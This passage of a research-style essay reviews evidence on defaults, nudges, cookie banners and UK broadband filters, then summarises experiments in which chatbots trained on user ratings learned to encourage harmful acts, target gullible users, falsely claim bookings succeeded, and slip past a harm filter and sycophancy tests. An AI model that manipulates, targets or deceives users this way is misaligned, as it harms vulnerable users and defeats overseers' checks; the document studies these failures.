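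All three could affect a content setting. An adult using a horror app may conclude that the company advises against graphic violence if it is off by default, or that it is ordinary if it is on. Someone who has had an explicit mode for a month may resent losing it, even if they would never have looked for it.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each cause. Each extra point for endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with an increase of 0.32 in d. Designs that triggered endowment had effects 0.31 larger, though this result weakened under a stricter analysis. Effort made no detectable difference, probably because few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments and companies vary this a lot. Chile, for instance, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later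 required a notarised statement.

Defaults affected consumer choices more than environmental choices. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, in Behavioral Scientist, suggests that this reflects how much people care and how far they disagree. Few people care deeply which search engine they use, and Google has paid Apple and Mozilla billions of dollars to be the default in their browsers. Environmental attitudes are stronger and more divided, so more people switch. This explanation came after the result and hasn't been tested directly, but a separate meta-analysis by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021), *The Nudging Effect of Default Options*, found a similar pattern, with larger default effects for choices about money than for choices about health or the environment.

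White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, ran four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample. Defaults had more influence when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. A chatbot subscriber has months to visit the settings menu, but the default can still influence users who never open it, because they spend no time on the decision.

### The dispute over nudges

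A pop-up that invites users to unlock something does not change the default. It is a type of nudge, which changes how options are presented without removing any or changing their price much. Researchers disagree about how well nudges work.

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on many kinds of nudge and reported an average effect of d = 0.43. This average may be too high because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) notes that when Mertens and colleagues corrected for moderate publication bias, the average fell to d = 0.31.

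Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias. The estimated effect fell to 0.04, and they concluded that no evidence remained that nudges work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, obtained averages between −0.01 and 0.08 with three other methods, but emphasised how much the effects vary. Even with an average of 0.08, 95% of effects would fall within 1.00 of it, from serious backfiring to great success. By Dung's account, Mertens and colleagues disputed none of the substantive objections in their reply.

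The corrections also rest on assumptions. The models behind the near-zero averages assume that true effects spread symmetrically around their mean, but Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive. Under that assumption, a mean near zero would require about half of all nudges to backfire and nearly all of those failures to go unpublished. The published record would look much the same if most nudges did a little good and a few did a lot, in which case the true average would be well above zero. Using only the positive results, Replication Index estimates a corrected mean of 0.37.

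This is a good objection to the claim that nudges do nothing. It is less useful for predicting the effect of an untested pop-up, because an average that leaves out the failures will be positive almost regardless of the true effect.

The average also combines very different interventions. In one of the pooled studies, a cafeteria served larger portions, and the effect was d = 3.08. That figure is inflated because everyone who cleared their plate received the same maximum score. The blog Data Colada describes another study, of dish choices in an imaginary restaurant, in which the nudge backfired (d = −0.24). Neither intervention closely resembles an invitation to unlock explicit scenes.

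Government trials give a cleaner estimate of how well prompts work. Two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to public services, gave economists their full records, including the failures. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that the average nudge in these 126 randomised trials, which covered 23 million people, raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, or 8% relative to the control groups. In academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points, or 33%. The economists excluded changes of default, so the figures mostly describe changes such as letters, reminders and rewordings.

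If a chatbot's hint persuaded 1.4% of users instead of 3%, the break-even point in the worked example would rise from about 17 remaining messages to about 36. The effect could be larger than 1.4 points, because a chatbot that someone talks to every evening might well be more persuasive than a letter from the council.

### What survives for defaults

Defaults fare better in this dispute than most nudges. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect for nudges that supply information and for those that help people carry out an intention. Defaults are "structure" nudges, which change how options are arranged. The corrected average effect for structure nudges was 0.12, or 0.23 using only the most precise result from each study. Both intervals run from zero to above 0.4, so it is unclear whether structure nudges have an effect on average.

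Szaszi and colleagues warned against expecting large, consistent effects but made an exception for defaults. For that exception they cited the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it adds no independent support. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked for publication bias, and one method suggested that eight studies with *larger* effects were missing, which would raise the average to 0.80. They advised caution because such checks are unreliable when results vary so much.

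Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, describe a more recent second-order meta-analysis, which pools 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 primary studies and about 30 million participants. The average effect was 0.27. One method of correcting for publication bias gave 0.29, while another, which allows for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, gave 0.004. Structure nudges averaged 0.40 and information nudges 0.23, a difference that could be due to chance.

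*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) drew on 269 meta-analyses covering incentives and training as well as nudges. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction.

The log-odds rule shows what these disagreements would mean for a setting that 5% or 30% of users would otherwise have on.

| Estimate | d | 5% becomes | 30% becomes |
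|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues | 0.68 | 15% | 60% |
| All nudges, Mertens and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.43 | 10% | 48% |
| Structure nudges, second-order average described by Conti and colleagues | 0.40 | 10% | 47% |
| Structure nudges, Maier and colleagues, most precise results | 0.23 | 7% | 39% |
| Structure nudges, Maier and colleagues, all results | 0.12 | 6% | 35% |
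| All nudges, Maier and colleagues | 0.04 | 5% | 32% |

The structure group mixes defaults with weaker techniques, so its average probably understates what a default can do. Single field experiments with thousands of people are enough to show that some defaults have large effects, but the typical size of the effect is much less certain.

### Effort and inconvenience

Researchers often call friction that gets in people's way "sludge". In *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) gathered randomised field trials that measured behaviour rather than self-reports. The trials came from 184 papers and had 2.2 million participants. They defined a nudge as a change that makes an action easier and sludge as one that makes it harder.

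Luo and colleagues found that changing the effort an option required influenced people more than appealing to their inner motivation, for example by setting goals or telling them what others do. Sludge and nudges had effects of similar size. They warn that publication bias may have distorted these results too. Their effort category also includes defaults, so the result does not isolate the effect of an extra click or form.

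If the finding carries over, an age check or a confirmation screen could prevent about as many unlocks as a shortcut would add. Either would deter people who want the material as well as people persuaded by a prompt. There is very little evidence on friction that works against people's interests. Luo and colleagues found only one paper on harmful sludge and three on harmful nudges, perhaps because companies have little reason to publish such trials.

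They also cite an experiment on active choice. When participants heard that green energy cost more, enrolment was higher among those who had to choose than among those enrolled by default. Enrolment under active choice can therefore fall outside the range between the two defaults.

### Cookie banners

Cookie banners are probably the most familiar permission requests. European law requires websites to get consent before they store tracking cookies, and sites that depend on targeted advertising earn more when visitors agree. An AI company that gains when users unlock content settings would have a similar interest in getting them to agree.

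*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three field experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. In one, about 36,000 visitors each saw one of nine cookie notices. Some notices listed cookie categories with every box already ticked, while others had the same list with the optional boxes empty. Among visitors who submitted a choice, 83.55% accepted every category when the boxes were already ticked, and 0.16% did when the optional boxes were empty.

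These percentages exclude the many visitors who ignored the notice. When the notice listed categories or individual companies with ticked boxes, about 30% of all visitors on phones and 10% on desktop computers accepted everything. With empty boxes, fewer than 0.1% did. The gap is still much larger than the average default effect would predict. Cookiebot, which supplies consent notices, had similar records from 2,000 websites, showing 98.84% acceptance with ticked boxes and 5.59% with empty ones. That difference could partly reflect differences between the websites that chose each design.

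Visitors almost never ticked an empty box to accept cookies, but when they saw plain "accept" and "decline" buttons and could agree in one click, more accepted than declined. The 0.16% figure therefore badly understates how many would accept cookies if both choices were equally easy. A low unlock rate can likewise understate how many adults would like a franker chatbot.

Highlighting a button had a smaller effect than pre-ticking the boxes. On notices that offered only an "accept" button, a contrasting colour raised acceptance from 39.2% to 50.8% on phones and from 21.1% to 26.9% on desktops.

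Visitors declined cookies about as often when it took five or six extra clicks as when it took one. Utz and colleagues suggest that people who want to decline will make the effort, but people who are only fairly comfortable with cookies won't make an effort to allow them. If content settings are similar, a restrictive default mainly keeps mildly interested people from opting in, and a permissive one mainly adds people who don't mind much either way.

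*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) studied 40 people during their ordinary browsing. A browser extension showed them consent pop-ups in eight designs, each four times. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Adding detailed options to the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

Blocking the page with a pop-up did not change the answers people gave, but they ignored the non-blocking version far more often. In 93% of cases they never went beyond the first page, which suggests that few people would find a filter placed two menus deep. The participants were few and young, and some came from a researcher's own network, so the exact numbers may not generalise. But every participant saw every design, so differences between people cannot explain the results.

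Nouwens and colleagues also examined 680 popular British websites. Half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% had one that was as easy to reach as "accept all". The law already required refusing to be as easy as agreeing, but it had done little to change the design of screens where sites earned more if users agreed.

### Mild and aggressive dark patterns

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz tested how effectively manipulative screens got people to accept something they might not want. They offered survey participants a data protection and identity theft plan and led them to believe that their own money was at stake. The researchers charged no one and explained the deception afterwards.

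The control group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining. In the mild version, the screen recommended acceptance and people who declined had to confirm their refusal. The aggressive version added further screens for anyone who kept refusing, including a countdown and a confusingly worded question. Strahilevitz (2022) gave these acceptance rates in a presentation to California's privacy regulator:

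| Version | Accepted | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

By the more cautious figures in the right-hand column, the design caused at least 56% of acceptances in the mild group and at least 70% in the aggressive group. The mild version had a d of about 0.55 by the log-odds rule, a little below the average for defaults and far above the corrected averages for nudges in general.

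The mild version also provoked less anger and backlash than the aggressive one, according to the University of Chicago Law School. In the inequality for hints, the mild version had a large δ and a small c. A company that tested both designs and tracked complaints or cancellations would have some reason to drop the aggressive one, but might see nothing wrong with the mild one.

### Asking again

Tom dismissed his companion app's invitation four nights in a row and accepted on the fifth. Measuring the effect of the repetition would require showing some users the invitation once and others every night. No published trial seems to have done this. Nouwens and colleagues showed everyone each pop-up four times, so they could not compare one request with four. The aggressive version of the identity theft offer repeated the request, but the extra screens appeared within minutes and alongside other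 tricks. The 12 to 16 points it added over the mild version therefore cannot be attributed to repetition alone.

A one-off experiment cannot fill the gap, because the same first result can lead to very different totals. Suppose users are invited every night and 3% accept the first time. If every remaining user has a 3% chance of accepting each night, repetition wears down most users, and 60% will have accepted after 30 nights. But if a tenth of users have a 30% chance each night and the rest will never accept, repetition mainly speeds up acceptance among people who were open to the idea, and the total never exceeds 10%.

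There is some evidence about why people give in. In Utz and colleagues' follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on a cookie notice said they did so because it annoyed them, and 13 said they did so out of habit. Respondents were a tiny, self-selected share of visitors. Still, if people answer a question to get rid of it, it matters which answer does so permanently. In Tom's app, "not now" brings the invitation back the next evening, while accepting ends it.

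Repeated messages can also have a lasting effect. Conti and colleagues cite research on home energy reports, which regularly tell households how much power they use. After the reports stop, their effect fades by only 10 to 20% a year. Unlike saving energy, which takes continued effort, a content setting stays on after one click.

### From cookies to explicit material

The largest effects in these experiments come from choices people barely think about. About 85% of visitors to the German shopping site left within ten seconds, and most people never notice what a tracking cookie does. Explicit material is different because many adults firmly want or reject it and can see at once when a chatbot produces it.

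Firm preferences should weaken every kind of nudge. Conti and colleagues cite research in which people's susceptibility to a nudge depended on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they knew about the nudge. If that holds for chatbots, a notice such as "we recommend this mode" would do little to protect users, but a settled dislike of the mode would protect them considerably.

Suppose 10% of adults want an explicit mode enough to find it, 60% would switch it off as soon as they noticed it, and 30% don't mind either way. If the mode is off by default, 10% have it on. If it is on by default, 40% have it on after those who dislike it switch it off. If 80% would switch it off and only 10% don't mind, that 40% falls to 20%. In both cases, the effect of the default equals the share of adults who don't mind either way. Defaults would matter more for swearing or moderately bloody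 fight scenes than for erotica, because that share is probably larger for them.

This calculation assumes that people who dislike the material come across it and know how to turn it off. Someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets may never see an explicit reply and so have no reason to check the setting. The experiments also had no equivalent of the embarrassment some people feel about unlocking erotica, or of a demand for identity documents. Both make it harder to turn the material on but not to turn it off, so a restrictive default could be harder to leave than a permissive one. British broadband filters are a closer comparison because they concerned sexual material and providers used different defaults.

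Each mistake also does more harm when people have strong preferences. An unwanted cookie does most people little noticeable harm, but an unwanted explicit scene can be upsetting, and a writer who can't get past a restriction may lose a whole project. A design that changes fewer people's choices than a cookie banner does could therefore matter more to the people it affects.

These estimates are least reliable when a chatbot does the pushing. Everyone in these experiments read a fixed form, notice or letter. A chatbot can choose its moment, adapt its wording to the person and use trust built in earlier conversations. Researchers have begun to study such dark patterns in chatbots' replies. The 1.4-point average for government nudges and the 15-point gain from mild dark patterns are reasonable starting guesses for the effect of a hint, but neither measures how persuasive a familiar chatbot would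 be.

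## What happened when content filters had different defaults

In July 2013 David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, announced that the country's four largest broadband companies would ask customers whether they wanted to filter out adult websites. BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media had agreed to this at the government's request, without a law requiring it. The filters covered every device on the home connection, as the government explained in *Parents unaware of internet filters says report*. They blocked pornography and other material, such as pages promoting self-harm or drug taking.

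Refusing a content filter or turning it off is much like unlocking a content setting, and millions of households faced that choice. Sky used two different defaults with the same filter.

### A question at sign-up

From late 2013, new customers setting up their connection had to say whether they wanted the filter before they could continue. According to ISPreview's *UK ISP Adult Internet Website Blocking Report Finds Limited Take-up* (2014), the filter box was already ticked, and anyone who didn't want the filter had to untick it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, collected take-up figures from the companies. Its 2014 report covered new customers, and its 2015 report covered new and existing customers together. The table combines the figures in BBC News' *New broadband users shun UK porn filters, Ofcom finds* and ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters*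 (2015).

| Provider | New customers with the filter, 2014 report | New and existing customers with the filter, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| BT | 5% | 6% |
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
| Virgin Media | 4% | 12% |

More than nine in ten new customers at BT and Sky declined the filter. On the German shopping website, 84% of visitors who answered a cookie notice with pre-ticked boxes accepted everything. The most likely reason for the difference is that people understood the filter could block sites they used.

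The ticked box may also have been a weaker default than it sounds. In evidence for the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications' *Children and the internet* (2016), Sky's director of policy, Adam Kinsley, instead described a page that asked customers to choose yes or no, with the "yes" button highlighted. If so, Sky's 8% is the share of people who accept a filter when asked and mildly encouraged, and those who declined did not have to untick a box. On either account, new customers had to answer, so they could not get the filter just by ignoring the question.

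TalkTalk's filter dated from May 2011, well before the others. ISPreview reports that take-up was 20% before the compulsory page and 36% after it. The 16-point rise is a rough measure of the page's effect, but it doesn't separate the effect of requiring an answer from the effect of suggesting one. Heavy publicity about filters at the time may also have led some parents to use them.

Virgin Media's 4% is very weak evidence about how people respond to such a page, because only about 35% of new customers got to answer the question on it. Engineers visited most new customers' homes, and Virgin believed the engineers often ran the activation themselves and skipped the question. Of the customers who took the filter, 87% chose it after activation.

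### Sky switches the filter on for people who don't reply

The companies had also promised to ask existing customers whether they wanted the filter, but these customers could easily ignore a message. BT interrupted their browsing until they answered, according to ISPreview's *Do 7 out of 10 Sky Broadband Users Really Censor Adult Sites?* (2015). By June 2015, 5% of BT's existing customers had taken the filter.

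Sky first emailed customers an invitation to turn on its content filter, and 5% of them did. In January 2015 it began emailing people who had joined before the filter existed, asking them to decide whether to use it. If they didn't reply, Sky turned the filter on. Sky told BBC News that most people ignored the email (*Sky switches on 'porn filter' by default*). The first time anyone in the house tried to open a blocked site, a page invited the account holder to adjust the filter or turn it off. Sky (2015) reported that 62% of the customers it contacted were using parental controls.

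In July 2016 Sky extended the approach to new customers, turning the filter on by default when their connection started, according to ISPreview's *ISP Sky Broadband Adopt Default-On Approach to UK Internet Censorship* (2016). Kinsley told the committee that take-up among new customers had risen to over 60% by October.

| What Sky did | Which customers | Share with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Made the filter available | Existing, a year after launch | 3% |
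| Sent a voluntary email | Existing | 5% |
| Asked yes or no at sign-up | New | 8–10% |
| Switched it on unless the customer refused | Existing, with no earlier choice | 62% |
| Switched it on at activation | New, from July 2016 | Over 60% |

The two rows for new customers make the best comparison, because the company, the filter and the kind of customer stayed roughly the same. Changing the default raised take-up by at least 50 percentage points, almost double the average gap of 27 points in Jachimowicz and colleagues' meta-analysis. By the log-odds rule, d is at least 1.4, about twice their average. But Sky did not assign customers at random, and the figures for new customers cover only about three months.

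Firm views about explicit material did not weaken this default much, if they weakened it at all. Sky's filter had three levels named after age ratings (PG, 13 and 18), and Sky had preselected 13. In *Online Safety Debate* (2016), Parallel Parliament's record of a Lords debate, Baroness Benjamin quoted Ofcom figures showing 61% of Sky's existing customers on the 13 level, 1% on PG and 8% on 18. Sky gave both 62% and 70% as results because it did not count the 18 level as a parental control. The concentration at the preselected level suggests that few customers had thought much about the filter's strength. If parents had been matching it to their children's ages, more than 1% of customers would probably have chosen PG for young children, such as six-year-olds.

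Sky offered a more favourable explanation, arguing that customers like the filter once they have it but miss their chance to turn it on because they are in a hurry or distrust pop-ups. That is plausible when the offer comes by email. It fits BT's experience less well, since BT's customers could not browse until they had answered, and almost all still said no. Some may have clicked whatever seemed most likely to get them back to browsing, as many people do with cookie notices.

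If nine in ten people had firmly not wanted a filter, most of them would have turned it off when Sky turned it on, so the low numbers don't establish that people rejected filters. Digital rights campaigners read the numbers that way, as in the Open Rights Group's *Ofcom report shows consumers don't want filters*. They later made a stronger objection, reported by BBC News, that switching a filter on for people who have said nothing does not give them an informed choice.

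Sky contacted millions of existing customers about its plan to switch the filter on, and only 27 people rang its call centre about it. Customers could refuse online, so the calls undercount objections, but the number is still tiny compared with the 30% who ended up with no filter. Most people who dislike a new default change it or put up with it without complaining. A chatbot company that made graphic violence the default could therefore receive very few complaints even if a large minority of its users disliked the change.

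The default for new customers was also fairly mild. Sky set the filter to the 13 level until 9 pm and to the 18 level after that. Some of the 60% may therefore have kept the filter because it rarely got in their way, for example if they looked at restricted sites late in the evening. A permissive default in a chatbot could last for the same reason if the chatbot rarely produced anything explicit unless asked.

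### Who the figures count

The two reports counted different people, so TalkTalk's fall from 36% to 14% doesn't show that customers were abandoning the filter. The first report covered new customers. The second also included many existing customers, who, at every company except Sky, were less likely than new ones to have a filter.

Sky's 30–40% also combines different groups. If 62% of the customers in the switch-on had parental controls and about 8% of everyone else did, an overall 30–40% means that the switch-on had reached between 40% and 60% of Sky's customers. ISPreview reported that Sky's 70% applied only to customers who had not previously made a choice, though the Daily Mail took it to cover all customers. Leaving out people who had already refused must have raised the percentage somewhat.

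Sources disagree on whether TalkTalk also turned its filter on by default. Sky wrote that it was the only company to do this for customers who didn't respond, but a January 2015 headline in Advanced Television read *Sky and TalkTalk filter broadband content by default*. Tony Close, a director at Ofcom, told the Select Committee on Communications that the two most successful companies had both adopted a default-on process. If TalkTalk did much the same as Sky, its 14% take-up seriously weakens the claim that such a default reliably produces take-up above 60%. TalkTalk may have started too late to affect the June figures, or its version may have been easier to refuse. The comparison between Sky and the other companies is therefore weaker evidence than the change within Sky.

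The companies also had different customers. Close described Sky's customers as very family-focused and said that a company with older customers might infuriate them by copying Sky. Households without children have much less reason to want a filter, and some may have unticked the box for that reason. BT told the BBC that take-up was 36% in homes with children, against 6% overall. For both figures to be right, at most a sixth of BT's customers could have had children at home, even if nobody else used the filter. That seems low, so BT may have been counting other parental controls too, or using a survey. The family mix cannot explain Sky's own jump from 8–10% to over 60%, unless its new customers changed drastically within two or three years.

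### Controls that parents have to switch on

Surveys of parents leave out households without children. Ofcom's annual surveys of parents of 5- to 15-year-olds found that awareness of the broadband filters rose from 50% in 2014 to 57% in 2015 and 58% in 2016, while use rose from 21% to 26% and then 31%. In a later Ofcom survey, which ISPreview reported while the Online Safety Bill was pending, 61% of parents knew about the filters and 27% used them.

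Take-up was low partly because some people didn't know about the filters. In each of these surveys, between 42% and 53% of those who had heard of the filters used them. The government research report *Parental Media Literacy* also found that parents' use of controls depends partly on how well they know and understand them.

In 2015, about half of the parents who didn't use filtering preferred to talk to their children or use other methods, four in ten trusted their child to be sensible, and about two in ten said an adult was always present. These parents had a view about how to raise their children and hadn't merely failed to find a setting. Of the parents who did use the filters, 97% found them useful, but people who chose a filter and kept it were always likely to approve of it.

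ISPreview reported that only 35% of parents in an earlier government consultation supported filtering by default, but Sky later found that 62% of households kept it. People who answer consultations often have stronger opinions than most, and a parent can object to the policy without bothering to turn off the filter at home. A company could not learn from either number alone whether its users endorsed a default.

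Vodafone blocked adult content on its mobile network by default, and only customers aged 18 or over could have the block lifted. Paul Morris, the company's head of government affairs, told the Lords committee that most people left it on, though he gave no percentage. Both the default and the age check favoured the restriction, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Explicit modes in chatbots are often also off by default and limited to adults. The share of users who keep a filter on is even weaker evidence of their preferences when they cannot turn it off, as with ChatGPT's filter for teenagers.

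### How many people wanted unfiltered access

Among Sky's new customers, about 10% took the filter when Sky asked them, and a little under 40% turned it off when it was already on. If the two groups were alike, roughly half of customers would have gone without the filter when asked but kept it when it was already on. That half includes people who didn't mind either way and people who never noticed the filter but might have minded if they had.

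The share of Sky's customers who preferred an unfiltered connection therefore probably lies between just under 40% and about 90%. That range is very wide, but it rules out confidently concluding from the sign-up page alone that 90% rejected filtering, or from the later default alone that 60% supported it.

Official statistics can obscure whether people chose a setting or got it by default. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government relayed the companies' estimate that over 95% of customers had "made an active choice on filters, or had filters applied". That figure combines customers who made a choice with those whose setting Sky chose for them. An AI company could produce a similarly high figure by counting both users who answered a screen about explicit content and users who ignored it and got the default.

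A customer could also prefer an unfiltered connection without wanting pornography. The companies' filters could block dating sites, social networks and, at BT, sex education. They also blocked some sites by mistake. Sky received about 110 reports a month from customers about wrongly blocked sites, and about 27 of those proved correct. A customer might refuse the filter to avoid such errors, or because they disliked a broadband company judging websites. The same problem arises when one chatbot setting covers erotica, gore and swearing, because a novelist who only wants realistic dialogue has to unlock all three.

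Some households may have kept the filter even though someone in them wanted the blocked material. The account holder controlled the filter with a password, and Sky emailed them whenever the settings changed, so a teenager or a lodger could not turn it off without the account holder finding out. An adult who shared the account might have been embarrassed to turn it off. Any of them could use a proxy site, a VPN or a mobile connection instead, and a quarter of parents with a filter thought their child could get around it. A chatbot account usually belongs to one person, so its settings should match that person's wishes more closely than a household filter matched the wishes of everyone in the house.

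### A filter that waits for the user

Broadband companies charged for the connection, so they had little to gain from what their customers watched. The pressure on them came mainly from a government that wanted more filtering. Sky's experience is good evidence that a company can change most households' filter settings by changing the default, but it doesn't show how companies behave when looser content brings them more business.

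Customers were also told about the filter only on a sign-up page, in an email or in a notice on a blocked site. Sky's notice was in some ways like a chatbot mentioning a setting, because it appeared just when someone wanted restricted material. But it appeared only after that person had tried to open a blocked site, so it was a response to a request, like telling Priya about the setting after she has asked why the scene stopped at the bedroom door.

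A chatbot can influence how many users reach the limit set by a default. Suppose 20% of users would eventually ask for something the default restricts, and half of them unlock the setting when they learn about it, which is 10% of all users. Now suppose the chatbot makes its stories more suggestive, so that 60% reach the limit and a third of those unlock the setting. The total doubles to 20%, although the company has not changed the default, the notice or the settings menu. A count of who has the setting on, like Sky's, would show the increase but could not distinguish it from a rise in demand.

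## Training experiments: what models learn from user feedback

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings changes in response to them, unlike a broadband filter, which works the same way however customers react. Researchers have trained small language models this way to see which habits result. Their experiments covered therapy, bookings, politics and advertising, and two of them have a structure similar to a hint followed by an unlock.

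### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave the first demonstration. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot answers opening messages that another language model has written in the voice of different users.
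2. A model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The software averages the ratings in each conversation, labels the top sixteenth "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth "thumbs down", and discards the rest.
4. Training makes the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second group less likely, and the updated chatbot starts again with new users.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only individual replies marked good or bad, which is how apps usually collect ratings. In each round, about ten of the 160 conversations per scenario were marked good and about ten were marked bad.

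The experiments covered 28 scenarios in four settings. In the first, therapy, users who wanted to gamble, steal or take drugs gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them. In the second, users asked political questions and rewarded agreement. In the third, they asked whether to try something risky for the first time, and in the fourth, they wanted a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booked. Each conversation began with a different message from a set of about 128,000.

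Before training, the model behaved well in almost all cases. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. In one test, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wrote that she was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model. A simpler method, which trained models only to imitate the best-rated conversations, gave similar results in early runs, but the models learned more slowly and less reliably.

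### Advice to people who are undecided

The users in the advice setting are a better stand-in for someone like Priya because they were still undecided, unlike those in the therapy setting. In one opening message, a stressed office worker asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax or might lead to worse gambling.

After the chatbot replies, another model estimates on a five-point scale how likely the simulated user is to take the risk. The software then draws the outcome at random, with higher estimates making the risk more likely to be taken. The conversation continues, and the user rates the next reply with that outcome in mind. Williams and colleagues set up the simulation so that users who took the risk had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.

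The trained chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Nobody had directly rewarded it for that. Each conversation's score averaged both replies, and the training software treated every reply in a top-scoring conversation as a good example, so advice in the first reply got credit for satisfaction with the second.

With "plays bingo" replaced by "unlocks the setting", the experiment is a two-turn case of the incentive inequality. The advice changes how many users act, and those who act give better ratings. The experiment removes one doubt about the theory by showing that an ordinary training method can find the indirect route from an early reply to a later reward, even when it explores only through random variation in the chatbot's replies.

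Other differences remain. Williams and colleagues built in the higher ratings, whereas a company would have to find out whether unlocked conversations earn them. Their users had also asked for advice, so encouragement didn't interrupt anything, while an unrequested hint in the middle of Priya's romance might annoy her. And the advice setting was the only one where the model sometimes misbehaved before training, which gave training something to reinforce.

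### Two users in a hundred

Not everyone would reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users gave high ratings for harmful encouragement and others for sound advice. Short notes in the chatbot's memory described each user, and the notes on the first group implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

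Even when only 2% of users belonged to that group, the chatbot learned to encourage them while treating the other 98% properly. In one comparison, two users differed only in their character traits, and the trained model gave them opposite kinds of advice.

The chatbot learned to target persuadable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both groups, the researchers replaced the trait with a favourite colour, red for the persuadable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more cautious. In another test, the opening messages did not distinguish the two groups, so the chatbot could identify persuadable users only from their responses. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with persuadable users and 20% with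 everyone else.

A companion chatbot with a memory has much better clues than a favourite colour about which users would switch on an explicit mode. Its memory may show that a user reads romances, writes late at night and agreed to the last three suggestions. If the chatbot mentioned the mode only to the 2% of users most likely to switch it on, the overall share of users who unlock it would rise by at most two percentage points, which only a large test would detect. An auditor posing as an average customer would probably never see the mode mentioned.

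But targeting is harder to judge for a content setting than for gambling. The persuadable users in the therapy experiment rewarded advice that harmed them, whereas the people most likely to respond to a hint about violent fiction include horror fans who would be glad to hear of it. A chatbot that mentions the setting only to horror fans might be making a useful recommendation, or it might be exploiting people who find it hard to say no. Its records would look much the same in both cases, because they seldom include users' reasons for unlocking the setting.

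### The booking assistant that changed the subject

In the booking setting, a user might ask for tickets to *Hamilton*. The chatbot calls a booking tool, which always fails with an error that the user cannot see. If the chatbot reports the error, the user tends to give a bad rating.

Training taught the model three ways to avoid reporting the error. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes it ignored the error and asked for more details. It also cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

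Williams and colleagues then tried using a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each training round. It was given the tool's error message, along with instructions saying that the user couldn't see the message and that hiding an error counted as deception. This filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, and the filter often failed to remove those conversations.

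The filter had blocked one way of avoiding a bad rating, but it had not changed the ratings themselves. A question about the weather is not false and may be considerate, so a judge that evaluates one conversation at a time is unlikely to flag it. The harm becomes apparent only when someone asks why the chatbot keeps bringing up the weather after failed bookings.

A chatbot with a content setting could fail in a similar way when a user asks for a scene that the default forbids. Suppose users give a thumbs down to "I can't write that with your current settings". A chatbot trained on those ratings could learn to steer the story away from such scenes before the user asks, so the user never learns there was a choice. It could also learn to get the user to unlock the setting beforehand, so that it never has to refuse. Filtering out pushy messages such as "turn on mature mode now" would leave subtler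 versions of both habits in the training data. Mentioning a setting is even harder to filter than discouraging a trip, because the statement is true and the user has a right to use the setting.

### Safety data, judges and standard tests

Williams and colleagues also mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. The examples came from two public collections in which people had compared better and worse replies. Even when the examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

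Filtering worked somewhat better overall, but no version was best everywhere. The researchers tried a plain question about harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of throwing them away.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. For bookings and risky advice, the judge missed much of the subtle pressure. For therapy and politics, it removed most of the plainly bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave badly, apparently because the remaining borderline conversations all pushed it in the same direction over several rounds of training. Hints about a content setting would almost always be borderline too.

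Standard tests did not detect most of the change. One test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests one. Another checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user says they like it. A separate toxicity test counts toxic sentence completions. Training on ratings often left all three scores nearly unchanged. When only 2% of users were persuadable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Mixing in safety data sometimes improved the scores even though the therapy chatbot kept encouraging addicts.

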